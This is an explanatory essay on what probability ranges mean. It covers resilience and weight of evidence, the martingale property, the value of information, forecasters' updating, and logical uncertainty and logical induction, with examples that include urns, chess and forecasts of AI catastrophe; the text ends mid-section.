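# Probability ranges: whether more evidence or more thought would narrow them

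## What people mean when they give a range for a probability

A probability range is a lower and an upper number that someone gives for the probability of a single claim, such as "10 to 90%". Forecasters give such ranges for elections, doctors for diagnoses, and researchers for the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. These ranges can mean different things. The person giving the range may expect new evidence to change her estimate. She may expect to change it herself by thinking longer about the evidence she already has. Or she may believe that the evidence supports no single number, however long she thinks about it. A listener who wants a better estimate needs to know which she means, because new evidence would help in the first case, more thought in the second, and possibly neither in the third.

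Ranges are puzzling because a single probability already expresses uncertainty. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the view that Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, call standard Bayesianism, one can model her credences with a probability function, which assigns one precise number to every proposition she has considered. When evidence arrives she revises the number by Bayes' rule:

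P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

If dark clouds are twice as probable before a wet afternoon as before a dry one, seeing them raises a person's credence in rain from 50% to 67%. This calculation doesn't require a second number alongside the credence.

### What a range could add

*Ranges of Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the puzzle as a dialogue between two election forecasters. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning, while Bob gives 30 to 43%. Alice objects that Bob's range reduces to its mean, because if he had to offer a bet and let her choose the side, he would set the odds at 36.5 to 63.5, just as she would.

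The arithmetic supports her, since someone who splits their credence equally between a theory that puts the chance of a win at 30% and one that puts it at 43% has a credence of 36.5% in the win. Kyburg argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) that ordinary probabilities can always replace probabilities of probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl adds that no single bet can distinguish a rational person who believes in a two-stage lottery from one who believes in the equivalent one-stage lottery (*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, 2013).

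Bob defends his range by saying he is unsure of the "true probability". That would make sense for an urn, where the proportion of red balls is a physical fact he could be wrong about, but an election happens once and has no such proportion. According to the post, Bob's range can still be useful as a forecast of where his credence may go once he has seen more evidence. Someone who has watched 10 draws from an urn and someone who has watched 100 may both put the next ball at about 60% red, yet one more draw will change the first person's estimate more. Philosophers use the term "resilience" for how little a credence is likely to move under a given amount of new evidence or further thought. The writer Gregory Lewis has proposed that forecasters state the resilience of their probabilities alongside the probabilities themselves.

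Resilience can change while the credence stays the same. In a medical example that Pearl takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, a patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, only because 10% of the clinic's patients have it. The specialist asks many questions and still thinks the chance is 10%. She would have hesitated to act on that figure before the interview, but an endoscopy may now be reasonable because further questions would hardly change it.

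One can calculate the range. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013, originally from a 1987 workshop) gives the example of a man who is asked for the probability that his football team will win. He hesitates because the answer depends on whether the league suspends a star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. He would say 40% if all three went against the team and 70% if all three went in its favour. Averaging his answers for the eight possible combinations, weighted by the probability of each, gives 53%. So "53%, range 40 to 70%" coherently reports his current credence and the lowest and highest values it could take once he learns those three facts.

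The range depends on which facts the person lists. Pearl gives the example of a hidden bell that rings only if a tossed coin lands heads. Someone who counts the bell among the things she might learn must give a range of 0 to 100% for an ordinary coin. Pearl therefore counts only the causes of an event and rival explanations of what has been observed, and leaves out the event's consequences. He also argues that it does not matter whether the person can obtain the facts. A doctor's estimate of 10% is no more secure because the patient refuses to answer questions. Heckerman and Jimison argue that, for a decision, only what the person can learn or work out before deciding has any value. Pearl's range describes how good the person's present knowledge is, while theirs describes how much it can improve before the decision. A listener who is told only "40 to 70%" cannot tell which is meant.

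In another of Heckerman and Jimison's scenarios, the football fan learns nothing new but has an hour to think through his estimate before the offer of a $5,000 even-money bet lapses. He expects a 50% chance that his estimate will end up between 50 and 60%. Heckerman and Jimison put the value of that hour of thought at about $150 and its cost at $50, so he should spend it thinking. Getting new evidence by waiting until kick-off, when he would know about the player, the field and the bonus, would be worth a similar amount to him, $140.

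A reader of the LessWrong post understood ranges differently, as the region where a person expects to end up after more consideration. The reply was that this, too, is a present belief about one's future beliefs. That is correct, so both readings are compatible with having a single credence today. But they differ in what would change that credence. Uncertainty is evidence-resolvable if new observations would reduce it, and reflection-resolvable if calculation, argument or deliberation would reduce it without any new observation. A range can contain some of each, and usually its author has not separated them.

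Another reader thought that a range is not a forecast, and that someone who gives one has no reason to favour any number in it over the others. She would name a number if forced to bet, but that would not give her a reason to favour it. She may see some considerations that favour 40% and others that favour 10%, and be unable to tell which are stronger or whether they are equally strong. Taking the midpoint would assume that they are equally strong. Philosophers call this indeterminate credence, meaning that several probabilities are permissible and none stands out. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends suspending judgment in this way. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent would always have a precise credence. If Elga is right, someone who gives this kind of range is not perfectly rational, though the range may still accurately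 describe what she thinks.

### Ranges, intervals and disagreement

Intervals for quantities and spreads of answers can both look like probability ranges. If a volcanologist says the chance that a volcano will erupt this decade is 10 to 30%, she is giving a probability range. If she says the next eruption will happen between 2031 and 2090, she is giving an interval for a quantity, in this case a year. If five volcanologists estimate the chance of an eruption this decade and their answers run from 10 to 30%, that range is a spread, which describes the group.

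The interval for the year is the easiest to understand. A 90% interval might consist of a 5% credence that the eruption comes before 2031 and a 5% credence that it comes after 2090, each a single number. Someone who gives many such intervals can count how often they contain the true value. The range "10 to 30% this decade" cannot be checked this way because, as Pearl notes of any single event, observing it takes the probability to 1 or 0. But if the volcanologist had specified what she was going to learn, one could check whether her credence later moved as she expected.

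The spread among five experts' estimates does not show how resilient each estimate is. All five may say 20% because they have read the same survey, then abandon the figure at the next gas measurement. Or they may differ widely even though new evidence would not change any of their estimates. A similar problem arises in machine learning, where engineers train several networks separately and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that under some training procedures this disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains.

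### Chance and ignorance

Textbooks usually divide uncertainty differently, into aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) illustrates the difference with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama described the evidence that bin Laden was there as "a 55/45 situation". This uncertainty was epistemic, because bin Laden was either there or not. Whether the helicopters and soldiers would get through the night without a mishap was largely aleatory, because the same mission, run several times, would sometimes have failed. In ordinary English, people tend to say "I am 90% sure" about a fact they may have wrong and "there's a 90% chance" about an outcome they regard as random.

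The same probability can reflect either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. Before someone draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black, the probability of red is 50% and the uncertainty is aleatory. Once she has drawn a ball but not looked at it, the probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because there is now a fact to find out. A wide range doesn't make sense for the next toss of a coin known to be fair, because nobody expects to learn or work out anything beforehand that would change the 50%. Someone who gives a range as a forecast of her own credence is therefore describing epistemic uncertainty.

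More evidence can reduce some of that epistemic part, and more thought can reduce the rest. The engineers Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it "by gathering more data or by refining models". Gathering data adds evidence, but refining a model may take only thought, as when an analyst notices that she has counted one risk twice. Indeterminate credence fits this scheme badly, because a person may gather the data, refine the model and still have no grounds for choosing a number.

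Their definition also depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is aleatory if she does not foresee a way of reducing it, though another modeller might. Pearl observes that a model that included a tossed coin's position and spin would predict almost every toss with certainty, given the starting conditions. Modellers leave these out because nobody can measure them in normal life. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise says that a richer model can explain variation that another model treats as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes starting from the decision at hand. It measures uncertainty as the loss a person expects even from her best available action, and looks at how much of that loss new data would remove. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore properly report different amounts of uncertainty if they face different decisions.

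Even with the model fixed, a claim that more data would help needs to specify which data. Young describes a case where a hidden fair coin has already landed, and the question is which way. All the available data come from a place where the results are random and unconnected with the hidden coin, so a million more observations from there would leave the credence at 50%. One observation from a second place, where the result always matches the hidden coin, would settle the question. The uncertainty is epistemic by any reasonable standard, yet more of the same data will never reduce it. Someone who says that evidence would narrow her range should be able to say which evidence, and how she would get it.

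### Three people who say "50%, range 10 to 90%"

Imagine three women, each of whom gives the same answer about a different question.

Ruth is asked whether the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. She knows that either nine in ten of the balls are red or one in ten are, and she considers the two equally likely. Her credence is 50%, and learning the urn's contents would move it to 90% or 10%. Thinking longer won't change it, but drawing balls could, so she should draw some if she is allowed to and the price is reasonable. Drawing one red ball and putting it back would raise her credence to 82%. No number of draws would raise it above 90%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the draw itself. If she has to bet before she can sample, she should bet at 50%.

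Someone asks Nadia whether the fortieth decimal digit of the square root of 7 is even. She hasn't worked it out, and half of all digits are even, so she says 50%. She could calculate it by hand in an evening, but she expects she would get the parity wrong one time in ten, so the calculation would move her to 90% or 10%. Her uncertainty is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from things she already accepts, so she can reduce it without an experiment. She should do the calculation if the answer is worth an evening, and repeat it by another method if 90% confidence is not enough. She could also ask a colleague who has already done it, which would use new evidence in place of her own reflection, so sometimes either more thought or more evidence can narrow the same uncertainty.

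Ingrid is asked whether crabs feel pain. She arrives at 90% if she judges by behaviour, such as how an injured animal guards a wound, and 10% if she judges by similarity to the human brain. She can find no convincing reason to rank one test above the other, and says 50% only when someone insists on a number. Another behavioural study might raise her 90% to 95% and leave the 10% unchanged, so more evidence could widen her range. She should look for an argument that would decide between the tests. If she finds one, her uncertainty was partly of Nadia's kind. Until then, she should be wary of any plan that is sensible at 50% but foolish at 10% or 90%, and see whether some option looks acceptable at both ends. For example, a cheap, quicker way of killing crabs in restaurant kitchens might well be worth adopting even at 10%.

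## How new evidence moves a probability, and how wide a range it can justify

Tom and Leila are each watching someone draw balls from an urn, putting each ball back before drawing the next. Each urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Tom has seen 10 draws from his urn, 6 of them red, and Leila has seen 100 from hers, 60 of them red. Before the first draw, both considered every proportion of red, from none to all, equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

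Applying Bayes' rule after each draw and averaging over all the proportions gives a short formula, Laplace's rule of succession, for the credence that the next ball will be red:

(reds seen + 1) / (draws seen + 2)

Tom's credence is therefore 7/12, or 58.3%, and Leila's is 61/102, or 59.8%. If each then sees one more red ball, Tom's credence rises by 3.2 percentage points, to 8/13, and Leila's rises by 0.4, to 62/103. Tom's moves more because many proportions are still plausible to him after 10 draws, while Leila has nearly ruled out proportions far from 60%.

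They can also calculate how far they should expect their credence to move. In the table, "typical change" means the standard deviation of the future credence, which is the square root of the average squared change.

| | Tom (10 draws seen) | Leila (100 draws seen) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in red now | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| After one more red | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| After one more blue | 53.8% | 59.2% |
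| Typical change after ten more draws | 9.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical change on learning the urn's contents | 13.7 points | 4.8 points |

Resilience depends on everything a person knows, including what they knew before the first draw, not just the number of draws. If Tom had known from the start that the urn's maker nearly always uses equal numbers of red and blue, ten draws would have left him close to 50%, and the eleventh would hardly have changed his estimate.

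### Weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the difference between Tom and Leila in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He argued that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds to the amount of relevant evidence on which the probability rests. He called that amount the "weight of argument". Most later writers say "weight of evidence", but Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase because the newer one can also mean how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers use it for the balance of evidence on whether a defendant is guilty.

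Peden applies a measure of weight to a puzzle from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may put heads at 50%, and still put it at 50% after a million tosses, half of them heads. The puzzle is that her probability hasn't changed, though she has clearly learned something. Ten heads in a row would have changed her estimate at the start, but would hardly change it now.

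The philosopher James Joyce distinguished three properties of evidence in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). Balance is how decisively the evidence tells for or against a claim, weight is how much relevant evidence there is, and specificity is how well it discriminates between the claim and its alternatives. Tom's and Leila's evidence has nearly the same balance, but hers has more weight. If a friend looked inside Tom's urn and told him only that it was between 30 and 80% red, that evidence would be unspecific. Joyce thinks that unspecific evidence may call for a set of probabilities instead of a single one, which would be indeterminate credence.

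More weight usually brings more resilience, but not always. Suppose Leila learns that someone swapped her urn for another after the ninetieth draw. She now has more relevant evidence than before, but only the last ten draws came from the urn in front of her, so her credence has become less resilient. A listener who wants to know whether an estimate will last should ask how resilient it is, not only how much evidence is behind it.

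### Why the average cannot move

Tom gives a 7/12 chance to a red ball, which would raise his credence to 8/13, and a 5/12 chance to a blue one, which would lower it to 7/13. The average of these two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is 91/156, which equals his current credence of 7/12, so he expects no change on average.

This is true of anyone who follows Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and suppose that exactly one of the observations E₁, E₂ and so on will occur. The average of her future credences is

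P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(H | E₂) + … = P(H and E₁) + P(H and E₂) + … = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second works because the observations cover every case without overlap. A coherent reasoner's present credence therefore equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later. This rule is called the martingale property because mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. The rule assumes that she will take in the evidence correctly and will not forget what she knew before.

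The property restricts which ranges fit with which estimates. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a dam is unsafe at 10% and says an inspection will take her to either 1% or 50%. If she thought the two equally likely, her credence today should be 25.5%. To stay at 10%, she must give the higher figure a chance of only 18%. With two possible destinations, the chance of reaching the upper one is always

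(present credence − lower end) / (upper end − lower end)

A range that extends much further above a person's present estimate than below it is coherent if they think the upper end is much less likely than the lower end.

### How wide the range can be

There is also a limit on how much a credence can be expected to move in either direction. One can measure the uncertainty in a credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. Write q for the credence after the evidence has arrived. The expected fall in uncertainty is

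p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²]

where E stands for the average over what might happen. By the martingale property E[q] equals p, so this reduces to E[q²] − p², which is the variance of q. The expected squared movement of a credence therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the variance of the future credence can never exceed p(1 − p).

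Ruth, for example, gives a probability of 50% and expects that learning what is in her urn will change it to 10% or 90% with equal chance. Either way it moves by 0.4, so the variance is 0.16. Her uncertainty today is 0.25, so she expects the evidence to remove 64% of it. The remaining 0.09 comes from the randomness of the draw itself.

That is a strong claim, and many people who say "50%, range 10 to 90%" probably do not intend it. They may mean that their credence could end up anywhere between 10 and 90%, with every value equally likely. The variance is then 0.053, so they expect the evidence to remove 21% of the uncertainty. If they think the ends are barely possible, the figure is lower. A listener therefore cannot work out from the two ends alone how much the speaker expects to learn.

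The limit is tight for small probabilities. The standard deviation of the future credence can be at most 50 points for someone at 50%, 30 points for someone at 10% and about 10 points for someone at 1%. Few people expect evidence that would reach these limits, because it would have to settle for certain whether the claim is true. Tom's uncertainty about the next ball is 0.243, and learning exactly what is in the urn would remove only a thirteenth of it, and about 1% of Leila's.

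### The value of information

The expected fall in p(1 − p), which equals the variance of the future credence, is one way to measure the value of information, meaning how much an answer can be expected to help before anyone knows what it is. A common alternative uses entropy, a measure from information theory that counts uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a credence p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

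and the value of information is H(p) − E[H(q)]. A credence of 50% has an entropy of one bit, and a credence of 10% or 90% has 0.47. By this measure, learning the urn's contents is worth 0.53 bits to Ruth, or 53% of her uncertainty, against 64% by variance.

The choice between variance and entropy matters more for rare events. Suppose the engineer gives another dam a 1% chance of failing. A survey has a one in ten chance of raising this to 10%, and otherwise it will rule failure out. The survey removes only 9% of her uncertainty as measured by variance, but 42% as measured by entropy. Variance depends on the change in percentage points, so a move from 1% to 10% looks small. Entropy is also sensitive to proportional changes, such as multiplying a small probability by ten or eliminating it. Anyone who ranks questions by how informative they are, as some researchers have done for disputes about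 AI risk, should therefore say which measure they used. Neither measure includes what a decision-maker could do with the answer, which is a separate part of its value.

Both measures are averages, so a particular answer can leave a person less certain than she was. Someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first lands heads, she has learned something relevant, but her probability moves to 50% and her uncertainty rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

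### Why a range needs a period and a source of evidence

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a gaffe before polling day and win if he does not. Say that there are three weeks left and that he has an even chance of making a gaffe in each. An observer gives him a 12.5% chance of winning. If someone asks her for the range of credences she might hold later, the correct answer depends on when:

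| Time from now | Credences she might hold | Share of her uncertainty expected to go |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0 or 25% | 14% |
| Two weeks | 0 or 50% | 43% |
| Three weeks | 0 or 100% | 100% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. Any claim that will eventually turn out clearly true or false has a range of 0 to 100% over a long enough period, so readers can't interpret a range unless its period is stated.

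Expected reductions in uncertainty also add up over time. If a forecaster at 50% expects to be at 10% or 90% by the end of the month, she expects to remove 0.16 of her initial uncertainty of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), which leaves at most 0.09 to remove later. If the evidence instead arrives evenly over 25 months and settles the question by the end, her average squared movement is 0.01 a month, a typical change of 10 points. If most of the evidence will come from a court ruling in the final week, her range for next month should be much narrower.

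The range also depends on the source of the evidence. Within the next minute, Ruth's probability could move from 50% to 18% or 82% if she draws one ball and replaces it, to 10% or 90% if she reads a label that lists the contents, or to 0% or 100% if she watches the draw she was asked about. Unless she says which source she has in mind, a listener could mistake the range from a single draw for the range from reading the label.

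### Whether people's credences move as much as they should

Augenblick and Rabin used the equality between movement and lost uncertainty to test real forecasters. They added up the squared changes in a person's credence over time and compared the total with the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). In the two-coin example, if the tosses come out heads then tails, the credence in two heads goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, for a total movement of 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and a first toss of tails gives 1/16 whatever happens next. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start.

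A researcher can apply the test without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw or how she should have interpreted it. She is moving too much if she repeatedly changes her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes very certain with little movement. The test uses squared changes because the sizes of the unsquared changes can add up to an arbitrarily large total, even for a perfect reasoner, if she moves in many tiny steps.

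A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. She can meet that standard even if she always ignores her earlier evidence and judges only by the latest item, but her probabilities will swing back and forth without ever settling.

Augenblick and Rabin looked at three kinds of forecast. In the first data set, 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probability estimates for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This tendency was stable within a person. Among forecasters who gave more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Random noise in how people reported their beliefs could also produce excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise would need a standard deviation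 of about 13 percentage points for someone at 50%, which they find implausible. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part rather than for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

Algorithmic forecasts of 11,753 baseball games from the website Fangraphs moved 7% too little. The algorithm uses how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. If leading teams now hold their leads more often, it will underestimate their chances of winning. Betting prices for about 286,000 sporting events on the exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, but the excess fell to 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. The market therefore came close to the standard, unlike the individual volunteers.

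The volunteers' 20% excess could come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to what they already knew, and the figure alone doesn't show which. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone following world politics sees a great deal of minor news, so overreaction to weak evidence could plausibly explain much of the excess.

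Wage expectations show a much larger excess. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey and found that movement averaged 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. This figure is not directly comparable with the volunteers' 20%, because wage expectations concern a quantity. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess. People also revised their expectations more when an offer was higher than they had expected.

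These results suggest that someone who bases a range on how much her estimate has moved in the past may make it too wide, because some of that movement may have been overreaction. If her estimate has moved by ten points in a typical month, she may expect it to move by ten points next month, even if the evidence she expects would justify a smaller change.

### If you expect to be more worried later, why not now?

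In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to fears of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. He had noticed that many people became much more worried when they tried a new model such as GPT-4. The added worry made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so fast, but people who had expected it already had the information and should have been worried earlier.

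His example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". You will put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it is not. Your estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. There is an 80% chance that your estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

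Carlsmith thinks people go wrong because a distant danger does not feel real. Someone may say 10% today without considering what she would think after seeing such a model. Or she may consider it, but guess that she would say only 20%, which gives her 18% overall. Then the model arrives and her estimate rises to 50%. If she had agreed in advance to sell a $100 catastrophe ticket for $30 in that situation, she would have expected the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then, but she would now value it at $50.

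The average also limits how likely your credence is to rise by a large factor. If it had more than a 50% chance of doubling, the average of your future credences would exceed your present one. In general, the chance that it will ever reach x times its present value is at most 1/x. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever take her above 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%.

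A reader of the essay pointed out that the same principle also limits swings back and forth. A coherent reasoner at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of moving to 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore below half a percent. A coherent reasoner responding to evidence would not expect her credence to alternate between two values every few days for a year.

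Carlsmith's argument works when a person expects her average future credence to be higher than her present one and trusts the judgment she will have then. It fails if she can predict only that her credence will probably rise. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A tenth of such waterfalls are big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you. You will probably find no sign and move up to 10%, but you might find one and drop to zero, so your average future credence is still 8% and you have no reason to start at 10%. For the same reason, someone who thinks advanced AI likely, and catastrophe unlikely even then, may coherently expect to become somewhat more worried for a while, but not to end up at 50% on average.

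It also fails if she has reason to distrust her future judgment. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she has boarded, but she should not raise her estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he accepts that this is a judgment call.

A further objection is that rational people's credences can drift in one direction for a long time. A reader of the essay cited work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on markets whose interest-rate forecasts seemed to change predictably. The urn shows how this can happen. If Tom's urn is 90% red, his credence will almost certainly climb from its initial 50%, and an onlooker who has seen inside can predict the climb. Tom cannot, because given what he knows, the possible rises and falls in his credence average out to no change at each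 step. The martingale property restricts only what a person expects her own future credences to be, so a run of revisions in one direction does not prove that she violated it.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be developed by then. Together the two numbers implied that, if machines more capable than humans were developed, he would think catastrophe only 8% likely. On reflection, he realised he would be far more frightened than that. He could have found this mismatch when he published, by dividing 5% by 65%. He is not sure that he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and he suspects that he was simply wrong before.

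## How thinking moves a probability without new evidence

Standard Bayesianism can't account for a discovery like Carlsmith's, which required no new evidence. It assumes that a person has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience, so only new evidence can change her credences.

The assumption comes from a basic rule of probability: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Consider whether the third digit of 758,439 × 990,452, counting from the left, is odd. Arithmetic alone settles the answer, so a coherent person must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Her credence in "odd" must therefore be 0 or 1 even before she does the multiplication. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make the same point about the 87,653rd digit of pi and trace the problem back at least to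 the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Most people would say there is a 50% chance that a digit of a product they haven't calculated is even. That seems sensible, but it fails a standard test of rationality. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and many Bayesians hold that a rational person would never accept one. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication and knows that the digit is, say, odd can sell this person a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it is even, and the buyer is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the buyer doesn't know. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that someone betting on a distant digit of pi would have to compute it to satisfy the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

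Bayesianism also gives little help to someone who notices that her credences clash. Suppose an editor puts the chance that a manuscript arrives by the end of May at 40%, and by the end of June at 30%. A manuscript that arrives by the end of May has also arrived by the end of June, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. She could raise the second to 40%, lower the first to 30%, or put both at 35%. Dormandy (2012) points out in *Rationality* that Bayesianism requires such a person to fix the problem at once, but doesn't specify which of infinitely many ways to choose. To choose one, the editor has to think again about when the manuscript is likely to arrive.

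### Probabilities for people who have not finished thinking

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a looser standard in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows, so her credences need to respect only the implications she is aware of. She may put "odd" at 50% until she does the multiplication and learns which answer contradicts arithmetic. Her credence must then go to 0% or 100%.

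Hacking also noticed that the usual Dutch book argument covers only the bets a person would accept at one time. It requires her credences today to be consistent with each other, but it allows her to have different ones tomorrow because she has thought more. That she should change them only by applying Bayes' rule to new evidence is a further assumption. Philosophers later gave betting arguments for that assumption too, but these suppose that she can list in advance everything she might learn and how she would respond.

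Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof doesn't settle what her probabilities should be before then. Someone who gave "odd" a probability of 99% without doing any arithmetic would meet Hacking's standard just as well as someone who gave it 50%.

Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone, and his main example was chess. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules and the position determine the result of perfect play, so there is nothing more to observe. A player considering a queen sacrifice may begin by giving it a 10% chance of winning, raise this to 50% when she sees that her opponent's king will have few squares to move to, and reach 99% when she finds a forced checkmate. If thinking could not change her probabilities, she would have no reason to spend time on her move.

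Chess also shows that thought can make an estimate more resilient. Chess programs usually search further when a capture is pending, because a few more moves could easily change the estimate, and stop sooner in quiet positions. But analysis removes only some of a player's uncertainty about the result, because the result also depends on her opponent's mistakes, which she cannot find by studying the board.

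### Working out a digit

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) considers a multiplication and puts the chance that the third digit of the product is even at one half. Someone could work out the digit in stages, first rounding both numbers and then using more of their digits. To judge how far to trust each stage, she can treat the digits she has rounded away as unknown, with every value equally likely.

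| Calculation | Result | Third digit | Credence in "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50% |
| 0.76 × 0.99 | 0.7524 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.758 × 0.990 | 0.75042 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.7584 × 0.9905 | 0.7511952 | 1 | 100% |
| 758,439 × 990,452 | 751,197,424,428 | 1 | 100% |

After the first rounding, a careful person keeps her credence in "odd" at 50%, though a hasty one would lower it because the rounding suggests an even third digit. The rounding could have shifted the result by almost 0.009 in either direction, and a shift of only 0.001 is enough to change that digit.

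With three digits the error is at most 0.0009, so the true result probably lies between 0.750 and 0.751, and she should now be about 80% confident that the digit is even. With the fourth digit, the result is close to 0.7512, and the remaining error is too small to take it outside the range from 0.751 to 0.752. The digit must therefore be 1, which is odd, contrary to what she expected.

The careful person made no mistake at any stage, yet her credence in the right answer fell from 50% to 20% before it rose to 100%. If she had run out of time after three digits, she would have given a reasonable estimate that favored the wrong answer. Thinking longer makes her estimate more accurate on average, but a particular hour of thought can make it less accurate.

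Logical uncertainty also links events that have no causal connection. Altair imagines Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, with no contact between them, each building a calculator and entering these two numbers. An observer who has not multiplied the numbers is 50% confident that each machine will show an odd third digit. She should be nearly certain that the machines will match, because both outputs depend on the same product. But if she treats the machines as independent, seeing an odd digit on the Chinese one leaves her at 50% about the Mayan one. Altair uses a solution from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to include the unknown product in the model as something that both outputs depend on.

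This matters even if the machines are imperfect. If each gets the digit's parity right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Similarly, two analysts who rely on the same unchecked formula may both have to revise their estimates when someone checks it.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard for the credences people hold in a claim before they have a proof. They imagine a reasoner who gives every sentence in a formal language a price between 0 and 1 and revises her prices each day. If she prices a sentence at 0.5, she must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow, mechanical process proves theorems and adds them to a list she can see. Her task is to set good prices for sentences before their proofs appear.

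Computer programs called traders bet against the reasoner. Each day, a trader uses the prices so far to issue orders to buy and sell. It must run in "polynomial time", which means that its computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A win or loss is possible on a given day if the theorems proved so far don't rule out the truth values that would produce it.

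Suppose she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader can buy one share a day, risking a limited sum until the proof appears, and then gain 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose one sentence costs 20 cents and another 30 cents, and a proof that at least one of them is true appears on the list. The trader can then buy ten shares of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10.

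The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices. This is weaker than the Dutch book test, because prices can still meet the criterion when a bookmaker who has secretly done one multiplication wins one bet. They violate it only if they contain a pattern of errors that a reasonably fast program could find and profit from indefinitely.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Their algorithm takes the traders one after another, limits each one's losses, gives less weight to those later in the sequence, and merges them into one combined trader. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to prices. If a trader buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one, there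 is a price in between at which it does neither.

Several results follow from the criterion:

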